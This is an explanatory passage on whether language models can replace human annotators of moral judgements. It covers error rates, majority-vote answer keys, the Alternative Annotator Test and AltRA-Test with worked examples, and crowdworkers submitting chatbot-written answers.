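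The models typically ranked in the top quarter. Claude scored 90% on purity in tweets, compared with 67% for the average student, and beat every student. But DeepSeek and Llama ranked below the middle on fairness in Reddit comments, and Claude was only average at telling whether a tweet had any moral content. The Reddit ranking is coarse because only six annotators labeled that data.

On average, the models missed a foundation in 19.4% of the texts that expressed it, compared with 52.7% for people, but they wrongly marked it in 16.1% of the other texts, compared with 10.1% for people. When a label is rare, false alarms can outnumber correct marks. Claude's false-alarm rate for care in tweets was 35.8%, so if 15% of tweets express care, Claude would correctly mark about 139 of every 1,000 tweets as care and wrongly mark 304. An average student would mark 75 correctly and 59 wrongly. Claude's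 labels could help someone find tweets to reread, but they wouldn't work as a finished answer key.

These error rates depend on the estimated true labels, which the model helped to determine. Suppose 20% of texts express care, and one of three people marks a text as expressing it. With the average human error rates, the text has a 29% chance of expressing care. If a model with the average model error rates marks it too, the chance rises to 67%, and the method now treats the two people who didn't mark it as probably wrong. This is reasonable if the model's mistakes are independent of people's. If the model and the most eager annotators wrongly mark texts because of the same angry words, the method will count their shared mistake as the truth. The risk is greatest for the news passages, which have only about 1.3 human labels each, so the model supplied 43% of their labels.

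Skorski and Landowska also had an independent expert review posts where a model found far more moral content than people did. The expert agreed with the model in most cases. But one published example calls someone's conduct "immoral and extremely disrespectful", and the researchers say no annotator detected moral language in it. It is hard to believe that trained annotators saw nothing moral in that comment. If it came from the Reddit corpus, they may have labelled it as thin morality, a category the study left out.

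The models also had different instructions. In the guide for the Twitter corpus, students were told to rely mainly on explicit signals, while the models were prompted only to identify which foundations a text expressed. These looser instructions may explain some of the models' extra "sensitivity".

### How the key can punish ordinary disagreement

Using a majority vote as the answer key biases the comparison between models and annotators. Suppose 60% of people think an act is wrong, and the key is the majority vote of three annotators. Each annotator's own vote counts towards the key, so she matches it 76% of the time. A fourth person from the same population would match it only 53% of the time, and so would a model that answered exactly as a typical person does. The model would look much worse than the annotators even though it was no different from them. A model that always answered "wrong"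 would score 65%, so the majority key favours models that don't reflect the disagreement between people.

Other answer keys have the opposite fault and mark too many texts. In an earlier paper, *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models* (2025), Skorski and Landowska reported that prompted models missed many cases of loyalty and purity in the same Twitter and Reddit corpora, and did worse than classifiers trained for the task. That study counted a foundation as present if any annotator had marked it. If three annotators each independently mark 10% of irrelevant texts by mistake, the key will wrongly include about 27% of those texts, and a model that correctly leaves these unmarked will appear to have missed them.

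### Leaving one person out

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, avoid a fixed key by comparing the model with each person in turn. They leave one annotator out, then ask whether that person or the model agrees better with the annotators who remain. Here is an invented example with three annotators:

| Act | Dev | Ella | Finn | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
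| Reading a flatmate's letters | Wrong | Wrong | Not wrong | Wrong |
| Cancelling dinner because of flu | Not wrong | Not wrong | Not wrong | Not wrong |
| Giving away an unwanted present | Wrong | Not wrong | Not wrong | Not wrong |
| Stealing a wallet | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Telling a friend's secret | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Not wrong |

We first leave Finn out. The model does better than Finn on the letters, because it agrees with both Dev and Ella and Finn agrees with neither. Finn does better on the secret. The other three acts are ties, which count for both sides, so the model and Finn are each at least as good as the other on four of the five acts (0.8). Leaving Dev out gives the same result. Leaving Ella out gives 0.8 for the model and 1.0 for Ella.

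The model beats a person if

ρ(model) > ρ(person) − ε

by a statistically significant amount. Each ρ is one of the shares just calculated, and ε is an allowance for the model being cheaper. Calderon and colleagues suggest an ε of 0.1 when the people are crowdworkers, 0.15 for skilled annotators such as trained students and 0.2 for experts. The model passes the whole test if it beats at least half of the annotators, after a correction for running several tests at once.

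Five acts are too few to draw a conclusion from, so suppose there were 100 with the same pattern of answers. With an ε of 0.1, the model would beat nobody and fail, but with an ε of 0.15 it would beat Dev and Finn and pass. The same labels could therefore justify replacing students but not crowdworkers. The choice of ε is a judgement about costs, and researchers should make it before they see the results.

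Calderon and colleagues tried the test on ten datasets with models from 2024, and at least one model passed on nine of them. None of the datasets was about moral judgement.

### Newer models on Reddit disputes

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) is a later version of the test that covers moral judgement and 2026 models. It draws three people's labels for each item, replaces one with the model's, and compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after. The model passes if one can be confident that disagreement (one minus alpha) rises by less than 10%. The test works even if different people labelled different items, so it can be used on Scruples, the collection of verdicts from "Am I the Asshole?".

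Among people, alpha on the Scruples posts was 0.38. These are the values after a model replaced one person:

| Model | Alpha with the model |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.45 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.39 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.35 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion parameters | 0.27 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 0.23 |
| Qwen3, 14 billion parameters | 0.10 |

The 10% rule allows alpha to fall from the human level of 0.38 to about 0.32, and the three small models don't meet that threshold. Gemini raised agreement, which means its verdicts matched the commenters' better than another commenter's did. The small models' poor results on the Reddit corpus therefore don't establish a general limit for language models. However, the Scruples posts and their comments have been online for years, so models may have been trained on some of the verdicts.

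Raising agreement is also a limited achievement. Calderon and colleagues prove that when the labels are categories, the ideal model for their test always gives the majority's answer. A model can therefore do well at this kind of task by always predicting the most popular verdict, but researchers would then learn nothing from it about the people who disagree. Omar and colleagues offer a stricter version that also fails a model for raising agreement too much.

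The test doesn't work when human annotators barely agree. In simulations, a model that labelled at random passed 62% to 92% of the time when human alpha was below 0.05, so the researchers recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. In the Twitter corpus, kappa for betrayal reached that level on only two of the seven topics, so passing the test on the other five would be weak evidence that a model labels well.

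### Using a model to look for mistakes

A model can also check people's labels without replacing them, by flagging the items it labels differently. Suppose an answer key covers 1,000 items, each with two possible labels, and 50 of its labels are wrong. A model mislabels 80 items, including 30 of those 50. The model and the key will differ on 70 items, and someone who rereads those 70 can correct 20 errors in the key. The other 30 errors will stay hidden because the model made the same mistakes.

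Adding more models helps only if they make different mistakes. In *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026), five models from different developers rated moral foundations in stories, and the researchers used the middle rating. They describe the models as "heterogeneous, not jointly biased", but the models' ratings could differ and still all be too high. Comparing the ratings with people's is a better check, and the researchers did this on 20 stories, each in English and Chinese. Agreement between models is weak evidence of accuracy on its own. In *The Moralization Corpus*, asking models for explanations made them agree more without making them more accurate overall.

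To find errors that the model and the key share, people have to reread a random sample that includes items on which the two agree. They should also record their own labels before they see the model's, since a confident answer may sway them.

### When the human labels come from a chatbot

All these comparisons assume that the human labels came from humans. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, checked this for 408 workers on the research platform Prolific who used ChatGPT at least weekly. The researchers matched the workers' donated chat histories to 712,930 submissions made between December 2022 and February 2026.

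About 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT for a submission at least once, but only 1% of submissions involved it. The top 5% of workers accounted for 64% of those submissions, so a moral dataset whose annotators happened to include several of them could have a much higher share than average. The researchers could detect only ChatGPT use, and most of the workers also used other AI services.

Of the affected submissions, 53% involved choices, ratings or other fixed-format answers, and 55% involved something subjective, such as an attitude or an evaluation. Acceptability ratings fall into both groups. Prolific's own detector screens only open-ended answers, so it wouldn't flag a rating that came from a chatbot. Researchers rarely caught the problem either, and approved 99.6% of the affected submissions, including all 60 that had a payment decision and came from studies whose instructions clearly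 banned AI.

AI use may be much more common on other platforms. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a survey about drones in mid-2025 and looked for signs of AI use, such as pasted text. They suspected it in fewer than 10% of responses on Prolific and more than 80% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The groups had only about 50 people each, and nobody could confirm which answers a model had written, but a gap that large is a good reason to ask where a dataset's annotators came from. Xu and Malkin found no AI use in a Prolific group that they had simply asked to avoid it. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk reduced the quality of the answers.

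Datasets such as ETHICS and Social Chemistry 101 date from 2020, before ChatGPT, so AI-generated answers from crowdworkers are mainly a problem for newer datasets. *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys* (2025) found significantly more AI-generated answers in surveys from after 2022 than in earlier ones. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had crowdsourced written answers said they had seen model-written answers. Six of the 44 kept such answers in their data without treating them differently.

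Pasted answers can also make a model look like a good replacement for people. Suppose people are evenly divided on each question, so a model matches a typical person half of the time. If one of three annotators copies the model's answers, the model's average agreement with the three rises to 67%, because the test is partly comparing the model with itself.

### What still needs people

A language model can apply an annotation guide to a million posts, but someone has to set the standard it applies. The model can't decide by itself whether the project should count a bare "that's immoral" as a moral foundation, or whether reading a flatmate's letters harms him if he never finds out. If the guide leaves such questions open, the model will still produce labels, and their consistency may hide the fact that nobody made the decision.

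Own-view projects need people for another reason, since they measure what people think. A model can predict those views, but only new answers from people can show whether the predictions are still right. The predictions also have to be right for each group the project wants to represent. Omar and colleagues tested this on ratings of chatbot safety by 123 people. Four models passed when the researchers pooled everyone's ratings. When they tested 13 demographic groups separately, only one model passed in every group, and the other three failed among Latinx raters. The failures were narrow, and 13 tests give a model many chances to fail. But in simulations, a model that followed a small minority's view rarely passed the pooled test, even when it made fewer errors than the people did.

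When a model writes the answer key, people can estimate its error rate by rereading a random sample of its labels. If they find 10 mistakes in 200 labels, the rate is probably between about 3% and 9%. When a model filters the key, they also need to read some of the items it discarded, because a model that discards every item it has trouble labeling could remove the cases on which thoughtful people disagree.

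A model can give the right label for a strange reason, and checking only the labels can miss this. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), both people and models chose the moral principles behind their judgements from a list, so the researchers could compare reasons as well as labels. They use the human majority as a point of comparison, without assuming that it is morally right.
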